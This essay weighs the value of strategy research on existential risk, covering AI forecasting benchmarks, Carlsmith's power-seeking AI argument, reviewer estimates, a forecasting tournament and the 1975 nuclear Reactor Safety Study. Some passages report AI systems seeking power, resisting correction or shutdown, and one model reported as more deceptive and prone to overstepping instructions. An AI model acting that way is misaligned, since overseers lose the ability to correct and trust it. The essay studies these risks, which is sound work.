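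More recently, strategy researchers at Forethought have discussed which questions can be left to later researchers with much better AI. One proposal is to focus on decisions that people must make before the world's capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times today's level. Its proposers guess that this will take about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Researchers would still study early coups, biological weapons, concentration of power and the first misaligned systems. The question of how to share out galaxies could wait, as could most work on the legal status of superintelligent machines.

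A critic replied that nobody can be sure AI's help will come in time. If there is a 50% chance that AI will later do over a hundred times as much work on a question, human work on it today loses about half its value. On a common assumption about diminishing returns, the question should then get half as much work as an equally important one that can't wait. The chance would have to be 90% for the question to get only a tenth as much, and the critic thought few questions justified that much confidence. For example, AI might improve at engineering well before it improves at philosophy, or outsiders might not have access to the best systems. The proposers thought that 90% was often reasonable.

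Another participant observed that thinking is unusually easy to postpone. Monitoring for new diseases and building defences against them take time that greater intelligence later cannot fully remove. If so, the prospect of AI analysts is a reason to start slow, practical mitigation now and leave some analysis until later, the reverse of Ord's order.

### How much analysis AI can already do

Forecasting is the part of analysis where AI is easiest to compare with people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

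Other comparisons support the same conclusion, but less clearly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the best models have probably caught up with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment earns its money from human forecasters, but its objection is fair. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus result, where people and bots forecast in the same season. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville says he thinks AI is close to competing with the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had written that it couldn't. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

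Most of a strategist's work is harder to score than forecasting. Typical questions in the spring 2026 round were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a certain date. The answers to such questions are known within months, but nobody will ever announce how a funder should have divided her money between reducing the risk from biological weapons and reducing the risk of losing control over AI. One scholar of business strategy argues that AI can do strategy if people make strategy verifiable, but that condition is hard to meet for existential risk.

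AI can still take over some parts of the analysis. In the cyberattack study by Murray and colleagues, experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attempted attacks, and a good forecasting bot could at least provide a cheap second estimate of those. If the 70%-accurate study in the illustration cost 1% of the budget instead of 10%, it would add 0.20 points even with square-root returns, over three times as much as before. Cheap AI analysis would therefore justify doing more analysis with a smaller share of the budget.

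### Why there may be too little analysis, or enough

Economists expect people to undersupply public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped pay for them. A published risk analysis is close to a public good, because a company that pays to find out which danger is worst bears the whole cost, while its competitors can read the result for free. This argument is weaker for philanthropists, because a foundation that wants the world to be safer also counts it as a success when someone else pays to avoid a risk.

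Careers in strategy research are also unattractive. Probably only dozens of people do macrostrategy on AI full time, and newcomers get little feedback on the quality of their work. One commenter on the 2019 proposal complained that donors can't easily evaluate very abstract work either, so they prepare only for dangers that many people can understand. He wanted the richest funders to back some projects that most people consider crazy. Another commenter answered that this makes sense only if such projects do more good than harm on average, which nobody had shown. Rozendal and colleagues asked donors to accept many failures for the sake of a few large successes. The grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser also sees a lack of strategic clarity as a bottleneck.

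However, there may be more analysis than outsiders can see. A reader of the 2019 proposal had heard that people at the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI were doing a fair amount of strategy work in private documents. Some of it may be private for good reason, because a study of possible catastrophes can give ideas to people who want to cause one. But unpublished work helps only people with access to it, and others may pay to repeat it.

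Mitigation also produces knowledge. Ord accepted that some early work on specific risks is worth doing because it shows whether a risk is credible. Engineers who build a filter against network break-ins will learn how attackers get past it, and their funder gets that information without paying for a separate study.

Decision-makers may not use what strategists find. Rozendal and colleagues concede that enough strategic knowledge may already exist, but that too few people may be willing and able to act on it. In that case, the money would do more good if spent on lobbying. Suppose that ten funders share the budget in the illustration equally, returns are linear, and one funder spends her whole share on the cheaper study. If the other nine follow her finding, together they remove 2.52 points of risk, compared with 2.0 if all ten had guessed. If all nine ignore it, they remove 1.8. At least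 three of them must follow her finding for the group to remove more risk than if all ten had guessed.

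## Long private studies of whether AI is dangerous

A year before Rozendal and colleagues called for more strategy research, Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, told an audience of effective altruists that hardly anyone had checked the basic case for working on AI. The published argument that an AI accident could derail civilisation consisted mostly of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Garfinkel said that people were choosing careers and giving away millions of dollars based on this book and some blog posts. He thought nobody would accept so little written argument in the case of climate change.

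In the usual story in those writings, a single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than any other system or person. Its designers give it a simple goal, which it pursues in ways they never intended. In the best-known example, a factory owner asks for as many paperclips as possible, and the system takes over the world's resources to make them. Garfinkel doubted that one system would leap ahead like that. He also pointed out that machine-learning developers use feedback to direct what a system does while it is still becoming capable, rather than giving it a goal once it is finished. He wasn't convinced that machines would misunderstand human wishes just because nobody can write those wishes down exactly. Engineers have trained machines to recognise faces, even though nobody can write down exactly how to do that either.

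He also doubted more broadly whether anyone could steer the outcome. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well could probably have done little that would foreseeably affect the world today, and early work on AI might be similar. A funder therefore needs to know both whether AI will matter a great deal and whether her money could change how it goes.

Garfinkel nonetheless said in the interview that society still spent far too little on AI safety. In 2018 he guessed that fewer than 100 people were working on AI safety or governance with the very long term in mind. He wanted more people to examine the case for prioritising AI because their findings could shape effective altruists' spending for years.

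### Why so few people had checked

Garfinkel's explanation was partly social. Many people deferred to colleagues who they assumed had gone through the arguments carefully. Some arguments existed only in unpublished documents or in people's heads, so outsiders couldn't examine them. Published arguments relied on concepts such as "optimization power" that were too vague to test. Machine-learning researchers who found the idea implausible seldom took the time to explain why, and people without technical training were afraid of sounding ignorant. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel’s “How sure are we about this AI stuff?”*, a response to the talk, agrees that the field had no good critics. Its author knew of nobody who was both qualified to refute the arguments and seriously trying to.

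Even when a critic did engage, the discussion could stop too early. Garfinkel's example was an exchange between the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson. Christiano had described a future in which people hand more and more work to AI systems that learn to seek influence, until many of these systems fail at once and people cannot recover. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objected that this fear doesn't fit what economists know about agents, meaning people who are paid to act for someone else. Garfinkel thought the objection important, but the exchange ended without settling who was right.

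Garfinkel noted in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that his interview came out about a year after he recorded it. By then, Carlier and Davidson (2020) had responded to Hanson's objection in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*. They concluded that the economic findings don't transfer easily to AI. Economists' models rarely include an agent more intelligent than the person who hires it, and small changes to the models' assumptions can change their results. Garfinkel was largely persuaded. Two people had answered a serious objection with one article, which suggests that some of the missing scrutiny would have taken little work. But the article only removed a reason to doubt Christiano's scenario and added no positive evidence for it.

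Garfinkel's criticism also met with objections. The organiser of a reading group responded to the 158-minute interview with 80 minutes of video, arguing that several of the arguments Garfinkel attacked appear neither in *Superintelligence* nor in an earlier published debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. He also found it hard to tell from a spoken interview which text Garfinkel had in mind. If he was right, Garfinkel was partly refuting a position nobody held, but the confusion also supports Garfinkel's request for a careful written version of the arguments. Another respondent thought the classic arguments were sound but that people had applied them too literally, and that newer arguments building on them should increase confidence in the basics. Garfinkel instead concluded that people who had overlooked problems in the old arguments for years should also doubt their ability to judge new ones.

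In an April 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself*, the economist Tyler Cowen describes asking GPT-4 for the leading refereed paper that uses a formal model to show that the risk from human-level AI is fairly high. GPT-4 named a 2018 paper on malicious uses of AI, which has no such model, and Bostrom's book, which is not a journal article. Cowen took this to mean that no such paper existed, and the people he asked couldn't name one either. He argued that if the chance of catastrophe were 99%, 80% or even 30%, somebody should be able to model how it would happen. He granted that the claims might still be true, and encouraged people who believed them to write the paper and to publish the referees' reports if a top journal rejected it.

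Asking a chatbot is a poor way to search the literature, but Cowen's challenge is fair to people who are nearly certain of disaster. It is weaker against someone who puts the risk at 5%, because she doesn't claim to know how the disaster would unfold, and 5% would still justify a lot of work. A formal model wouldn't settle the matter by itself either, because its output would depend on guessed numbers.

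### Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations

Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, had already begun to fill the gap with a different kind of study. Its staff wrote what they call worldview investigations, long reports that each answer one fundamental question with a best guess, usually a number, such as when people will build AI that transforms the economy or how hard it will be to make it behave as intended.

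The grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser thinks the lack of strategic clarity is a worse problem for AI than for biological risks. He writes that it is very hard to tell which intermediate goals would reduce the risk from AI and which would increase it. Even people who share the same aims disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive, how fast it will then improve and what a good plan would look like. He advises researchers to address the big question directly and reach a numerical answer, even though they will not be able to fully justify it and will have to revise it later.

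He also now thinks that one-off papers of under 100 pages usually add little to this kind of understanding. He learns more from studies that take one to five years of full-time work. The foundation's reports on AI timelines total about 355,000 words, or nearly 1,200 pages at his rate of 300 words per page. His own report on consciousness, which covers what sorts of beings deserve moral concern, is about 145,000 words long.

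Muehlhauser's main example from outside the foundation is a series of papers by the researcher Saif Khan on the computer chip supply chain. After five papers, Muehlhauser still couldn't tell whether Khan was making strategic progress. By about the eighth, two years in, Khan had examined most of the key premises and had a robust case for particular policies. A commenter replied that this example supports short papers, because Khan published his findings piece by piece and others could criticise each piece before he built on it. Muehlhauser answered that the method works when one author or team carries the background knowledge from paper to paper, but almost never works when different authors build on each other's short papers.

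The commenter seems to have the stronger argument. Christiano, Hanson, and Carlier and Davidson made progress on one question through separate short pieces. And the foundation's best-known report on AI danger is about 27,000 words, or only 90 pages by Muehlhauser's conversion.

It is hard to find a decision about AI that one of these reports clearly changed, though Muehlhauser credits a report on animal welfare with helping the foundation decide to expand its grants for fish. The timelines reports had at least one documented use, since *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* drew on the foundation's investigations for its first number. But that report states that its views are personal and not the foundation's. It also leaves out what anyone could do to lower the risk and how such work compares with other causes. The reports may well have influenced grants indirectly, by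 changing what the staff believed, but an outsider can't measure that.

### Carlsmith's calculation

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is close to the written argument that Garfinkel had asked for. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion; make and carry out plans; and understand what they would gain by having power over people. Carlsmith worries that, because power helps with almost any objective, if developers give such a system slightly wrong objectives, it may have a reason to acquire power. Unlike a damaged nuclear plant, it may also have a reason to resist people who try to correct it.

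Joe Carlsmith's report "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" divides its argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming that all the earlier ones are true, so he could multiply the probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
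| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was least sure how to think about the third premise. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power. But developers only need one that doesn't seek power in the situations it will meet, and they might get one by training strongly against any power-seeking they can observe. For the fourth premise, he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings, though he doubted that competing companies and countries would all respond to them. The fifth is far from certain because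 a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

Carlsmith advised readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. Some people argue that splitting a prediction into many steps biases the result downwards, because forecasters hesitate to give any step a very high probability and underestimate how much the truth of one step should raise their confidence in the next. An appendix therefore restates the argument with fewer premises. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, for example if a developer built such a system out of scientific curiosity. Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points for cases like that. He also noted that his friends and colleagues were mostly already worried about AI, and that very specific visions of the future are usually wrong.

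By May 2022 his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Raising the first five probabilities to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would be enough to give 10.4%, and none of those changes is larger than 12 points. Since such modest adjustments can double the estimate, 5% and 10% are hardly different findings.

The premises in Carlsmith's report may be more useful than the overall probability he gets by multiplying them. *Superintelligence* had left critics unsure what to attack, while a reader of Carlsmith's report can reject one line of the table and see how the total changes. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) turns the premises into separate claims that researchers can look for evidence about. One is that some AI systems will detect whether they are in training or in use. Claude 4.6's comments on Apollo Research's tests are evidence on a closely related question.

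However, a funder can't decide what to pay for from the table alone. Halving any one of the six probabilities halves the total, so she would also need to know which is cheapest to lower, and Carlsmith's numbers don't show that.

### How far the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and give their own probabilities. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains twelve of the reviews, including two that arrived later. The overall estimates range from 0.00002%, by the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median is about 3%, but it doesn't represent any wider group because Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers.

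In 2023 Good Judgment collected forecasts on the same premises from 21 superforecasters. The table compares their median answers with those of Carlsmith and two reviewers, Garfinkel (among the optimists) and Daniel Kokotajlo (among the pessimists).

| Premise | Garfinkel | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible to build | 30% | 80% | 65% | 77% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
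| Safe ones much harder | 15% | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 50% | 25% | 65% | 90% |
| Humanity loses power | 30% | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | 75% | 40% | 95% | 98% |
| Overall estimate | 0.4% | 1% | 5% | 65% |

Disagreements that look reasonable on each of six premises can produce very different results when the answers are multiplied together. Garfinkel's and Kokotajlo's answers never differ by more than a factor of five on a single premise, but Kokotajlo's multiply to 44% and Garfinkel's to 0.4%, a gap of more than a hundredfold. Kokotajlo's overall estimate is higher than the product of his answers, probably because he distrusts arguments with many steps.

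The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower probabilities to the last three. They thought it fairly likely that someone would build dangerous systems, but very unlikely that people would fail to stop those systems. Carlsmith moved only slightly towards their estimates because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how far their forecasting skill extends to distant events, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

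Thorstad also kept to his view. In his review he had given the third premise a probability of only 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. Five years later, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that Carlsmith and others have shown something much weaker than they need. Power may be useful for almost any goal, but it doesn't follow that an agent will seek it whatever the consequences. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For the argument to work, AI systems would have to care so little about everything else that they would permanently disempower humanity to get what they want.

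He accepts that training can give AI systems the wrong goals. One agent that was supposed to open chests with keys learned to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. But he writes that most known examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the kind of error that would lead to catastrophe. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

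That refusal is weak evidence because it shows how a model answers a question with an obvious right answer, while the worry is about what more capable systems will do in the middle of a long task. By Jackson's account, OpenAI's abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to overstep its instructions, which doesn't fit the idea that better understanding makes such faults disappear. Still, deceiving users or overstepping instructions is much less serious than disempowering humanity, and Thorstad is right that someone has to supply an argument connecting the two.

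Several researchers have tried to express the argument mathematically, which is closer to what Cowen wanted. In a model published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, an agent has power if it can reach valuable states in the future, and in a certain sense most possible goals favour keeping options open. Being shut down closes off options, so an agent with such a goal has a reason to avoid it. Thorstad replies that this again doesn't show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. The theorem also gives no probability of disaster, which Cowen had asked for too. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk*, Carlsmith announced that his argument would appear in an Oxford University Press volume, which has Thorstad as one of its three editors.

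### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The estimates of people who disagree about AI risk might converge if they argued with each other for months with money at stake. Such contests usually reward accurate predictions, but Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* why that works badly for this subject. Forecasters would wait decades to learn whether they were right, and it is hard to find earlier events that can stand in for the distant ones. It would also be impossible to reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction.

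The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was an attempt to get round this. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. They forecast in four stages and discussed their reasons in between. The organisers paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other people's forecasts, hoping that these abilities would be early signs of good judgement about the long run.

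According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of human extinction at 6%. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. Few participants, even the most active, changed their minds. The refereed journal version, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues' *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), also reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* likewise reports that the hoped-for convergence did not happen.

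The format may partly explain why participants didn't converge. They exchanged written comments, mostly with anonymous team-mates, and one recalled waiting over a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another had wanted to set up calls to explore the disagreements. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But Carlsmith and his reviewers worked from a detailed written argument and answered each other point by point, and they didn't converge either.

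The experts' median also shouldn't be read as the opinion of experts in general. About 42% of the participating experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and experts who volunteer to spend months discussing existential risk are probably more worried about it than those who decline.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers are now known, including four about AI. Three were about how well language models would do on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

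| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on mathematics problems (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on general knowledge (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on reading comprehension (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more than the experts, but this does not show that the experts are also nearer the truth about the danger. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, because both also got other things wrong, such as expecting clean hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends. There was almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and how high they put the long-term risks. *Is it so much to ask* cites an earlier literature review by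 Muehlhauser, which found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods can also do so over long ones.

The scores are evidence about Carlsmith's first premise, which concerns how soon capable systems will arrive, and estimates like Garfinkel's 30% now look much too low. If a reader treats the first two premises as certain and leaves the other estimates unchanged, those estimates multiply to 1.7% for Garfinkel, 9.9% for Carlsmith and 63% for Kokotajlo. The gap between Garfinkel and Kokotajlo shrinks from more than a hundredfold to 37-fold. Most of the remaining gap comes from their disagreement about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could regain control after a serious failure.

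Forecasts of the next few years may not resolve those questions. The tournament's most and least worried participants agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators, so most of the near-term events they expected would not change either side's mind. The next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

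### Why worry lasts longest about risks that are hard to analyse

Garfinkel later pointed out that the risks people worry about most also tend to be the hardest to study. Ord's book *The Precipice* ranks unaligned AI as the greatest threat to humanity's future, well above nuclear war and climate change, but Ord also calls the case for AI risk the most speculative case for any major risk he covers. People who study climate change have tested models and records of past temperature changes. When Garfinkel wrote, people studying AI risk had loose analogies, abstract arguments and observations of systems that played video games. They can now observe far more capable systems, but still not the ones that worry them most.

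His explanation is that a new threat often sounds as if it might have something like a 10% chance of ending in disaster, but he thinks that about nine times out of ten, people would become less worried if they could study it properly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten threats start at 10% each, and that a thorough study lowers a threat to 1% in nine cases out of ten and raises it to 91% in the tenth. If researchers can study only five of the threats, there is a 59% chance that all five drop to 1%. The five highest-rated threats would then all be ones that nobody could study.

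That is not a reason to lower the estimates for those five. In the example, studying a threat leaves the estimate at 10% on average, so 10% is the right figure for a threat that nobody has managed to study. Garfinkel agrees that people can sensibly worry most about AI while expecting that they would probably worry less if they understood it better. But a high estimate for such a threat may mean only that nobody could rule it out. When evidence can't move an estimate far, the result depends heavily on the starting point. Some people seem to start near 50% and look for reasons to go lower, while Garfinkel starts low and needs reasons to go higher. That difference alone could explain much of the spread among Carlsmith's reviewers.

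Very low estimates have a different weakness, which is that even a small chance of a mistake in the reasoning can outweigh the estimate itself. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind Thorstad's 0.00002% contains a serious mistake, and that the risk would be 5% if it did. That possibility alone adds 0.05%, which is 2,500 times his estimate. An estimate that low is therefore believable only if its author is almost certain of the whole argument. High estimates are much less sensitive to this kind of doubt. A 1% chance that the true figure is 5% lowers Soares's 77% to about 76%.

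People are also bad at expressing small probabilities. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, the answers were about six orders of magnitude lower than when they asked for percentages. An institute staff member thought the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions. Even a much weaker effect could make it hard to tell a 1% estimate from a 0.01% estimate.

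A funder may not need to settle these disputes before she acts. Garfinkel put the risk at 0.4%, one of the lower estimates, but had said not long before that society was spending far too little on AI safety. If she only needs to decide whether AI safety deserves more money than it gets, she can make the same decision whether she believes him or Kokotajlo, and a study that resolved their disagreement would be of little use to her. It would be much more useful to a government deciding whether to halt AI development, because a halt might be worthwhile if Kokotajlo is right but would be a very large sacrifice if Garfinkel is.

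## The US Reactor Safety Study: an analysis that redirected safety work

It is easier to judge whether analysis changes what people do from the history of nuclear power than from the private studies of AI risk. The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated how likely different kinds of reactor accident were. The accident engineers had prepared for most turned out to be a small part of the danger.

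A reactor needs cooling even after shutdown, because the radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat. If the cooling water escapes or stops flowing for long enough, the fuel melts. Until the 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, made designers list the accidents they considered credible and add safety features for each. Engineers judged what was credible without calculating probabilities. Much of the safety effort went into one case, the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, according to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the US nuclear regulator.

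Preparing for a large break doesn't fully prepare a plant for a small one. After a large break, the pressure in the reactor collapses, so pumps that move a lot of water at low pressure can flood the fuel. A small break leaves the pressure high, so operators need different pumps that can force water in against that pressure.

Engineers had tried to calculate accident probabilities before. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes two estimates from the mid-1960s. One, based on very little operating data, could only show that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. The other put the chance at between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year. The commission's staff thought the figures were useless, and the commission didn't publish them.

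### Seventy years of work in three

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel, a critic of the commission, asked to see the unpublished report. The commission refused but promised a new study. It also wanted evidence to help Congress decide whether to extend the law on insurance for nuclear accidents, and its officials hoped to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. None of these reasons had much to do with changing safety engineers' priorities.

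Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, and Saul Levine of the commission managed it from day to day. They began in the summer of 1972 and took three years. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, carries the name of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation in January 1975. The study involved 60 people as well as consultants, and took 70 person-years of work and about $4 million. The 51 strategists and forecasters in McAleese's count of the AI safety field would need about 16 months to do that much work, if they all worked on nothing else.

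The team based its calculations on two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which represented the two main American reactor types.

### How event trees and fault trees work

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works. Each route through the tree is a possible accident. Suppose a plant like Surry loses its outside electricity supply, which the team expected to happen about once in five years. The backup system that feeds cooling water then fails 1.5 times in 10,000. One time in five, nobody restores the outside supply within about an hour, which is too late to use the normal cooling system instead. The analyst multiplies along the route:

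0.2 per year × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 per year, or six core melts per million years of operation

Few safety systems had failed often enough for analysts to measure a probability such as 1.5 in 10,000 directly. The team therefore used fault trees, which start from a system's failure and work back to its causes. In the team's simplified example, a plant's emergency equipment needs alternating current to run and direct current to switch it on. If each supply has a 0.001 chance of failing, and losing either disables the equipment, the chance of failure is about 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002. Alternating current, however, can come from the grid or from diesel generators at the plant. Both sources must fail for the plant to lose it, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. The tree continues down to pumps, valves and human mistakes for which there are records. Reactors had too short a history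 to provide enough data, so the team also used failure data from coal and oil power stations and chemical plants.

Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose an earthquake has a one in 1,000 chance of disabling each of two safety systems. The chance that it disables both is one in a million if the failures are independent, and one in 1,000 if whatever disables one always disables the other. The team thought neither extreme was likely and took a middle value of about 3 in 100,000. Its answer could therefore have been wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction, even with perfect data on each system separately.

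### Small leaks, lost power and human mistakes

The table gives the team's central estimates for a plant like Surry.

| Starting event | How often it happens | Core melts per million years of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Large break (over 6 inches across) | Once in 10,000 years | 3 |
| Medium leak (2 to 6 inches) | 3 times in 10,000 years | 6 |
| Small leak (½ to 2 inches) | Once in 1,000 years | 20 |
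| Loss of outside power | Once in 5 years | 6 |

The team estimated an overall rate of one core melt per 20,000 years of operation, or 50 per million, so large breaks accounted for only about 6% of the danger. At Peach Bottom, pipe breaks of all sizes contributed very little. Most of the danger there came from "transients", events that force the operators to shut the reactor down. These happened about ten times a year, and each time the plant relied on its systems for removing the remaining heat.

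Small leaks ranked above large breaks because they were ten times as common and the pumps that dealt with them weren't much more reliable. The margins of error were wide enough that the order could have been reversed. Human error also contributed, because after a leak an operator had to reset the cooling system by hand partway through the emergency.

The team also found at least one cheap fix. At Surry, two valves in a row kept high-pressure water out of an emergency cooling system not built to withstand it. If both failed, the water would burst that system's pipes outside the containment building, which is meant to hold in radioactivity. One valve could be stuck open for years without anyone noticing. The team estimated that this accident would happen four times per million years and found that it dominated the risk of the largest releases. Testing the valves every month would make it about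 20 times less likely, preventing 3.8 core melts per million years, compared with 3 for making large breaks impossible.

### The 1978 review and the regulator's retreat

Critics complained the study sounded far too certain, and after letters from Congressman Morris Udall the new regulator appointed seven experts to examine it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and recommended using it more widely. But they could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and believed the margins of error were "greatly understated". The data were often inadequate, some of the statistics were wrong, and the calculations were so hard to follow that outsiders struggled to check them. The executive summary, which most politicians and journalists read instead of the full report, played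 down both the uncertainty and the possible harm.

The reviewers also doubted that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the study claimed. Rasmussen's team had, for example, judged serious fires unlikely without calculating their probability. Seven months before the final report appeared, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged more than 1,600 cables. The team then added a rough estimate of ten core melts per million years from such fires, more than three times its figure for large breaks at Surry.

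Another of the review's findings matters more to whether analysis changes mitigation. Three years after the study appeared, Lewis and colleagues found that the regulator's research and rules still gave too little attention to transients, small leaks and human error. They wanted the people who calculated risks to work more closely with the people who licensed plants.

The regulator's own records support this. A letter from Lewis (1979), a lawyer at the agency and not the physicist who led the review, encloses a staff survey from December 1978. According to the survey, staff had often cited the study, but mostly to support conclusions they had already reached, and they had seldom based decisions on it. The letter also encloses the January 1979 policy statement, in which the commissioners withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said they no longer considered the overall risk figure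 reliable. They still supported wider use of the method. Newspapers reported the withdrawal but largely missed the support. *The New York Times*, for example, ran the headline "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study".

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, about two months after the policy statement, a cooling pump failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps didn't deliver water either. A relief valve opened to let out pressure and then stuck open, but an indicator in the control room showed it as closed. Cooling water drained through the valve. The operators misunderstood what was happening and shut down pumps they needed, and part of the core melted.

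The accident at Three Mile Island was a small leak that followed a transient and that human mistakes made worse. Rasmussen's team had not predicted the exact sequence, and Bartel notes that its analysis of Surry included no case of operators turning off pumps because they had misread an instrument. The Three Mile Island reactor also had a different design from Surry's. But the team had identified the right kind of accident, and it had correctly expected the containment building to hold most of the radioactivity.

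The accident did less to support the team's overall estimate of one melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. American reactors of these types had run for about 200 years in total by 1975. No more than 100 plants were operating, so the total was fewer than 600 years by March 1979. At the estimated rate, the chance of a melt in that time was at most 3%. Multiplying the rate by five, the study's own margin of error for its accident probabilities, raises that figure to about 14%. One accident can't settle the true rate, but it fits the reviewers' complaint about understated uncertainty better than it fits the original estimate.

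The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now says the study was "rescued by a major reactor accident". The commission soon paid for new research on human error, fires and earthquakes. It adopted a rule on total loss of alternating-current power in 1988, and in 1990 it published a study of five plants, using the same approach and 15 more years of data. In a 1995 policy statement, it called for probabilistic analysis in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. In 1998 it issued guidance on using probabilistic analysis to decide whether a plant could change the terms of its licence.

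The accident would probably have drawn attention to small leaks even if nobody had done the study. The 1988 rule is better evidence that analysis made a difference, because Rasmussen's team had singled out loss of power as a danger 13 years earlier, and Three Mile Island had not lost its power supply. The danger proved real in 2011, when a tsunami knocked out the emergency power at Fukushima in Japan and three reactors melted down. Still, 13 years is a long delay, and a funder who pays for a study of AI risk shouldn't assume that anyone will act on it quickly.

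### What carries over to AI

Murray and colleagues' model of AI-assisted cyberattacks works much like an event tree, since it multiplies estimates along the path from attempt to damage. Rasmussen's team had failure records, but Murray and colleagues had to rely on the judgement of experts, who disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attacks.

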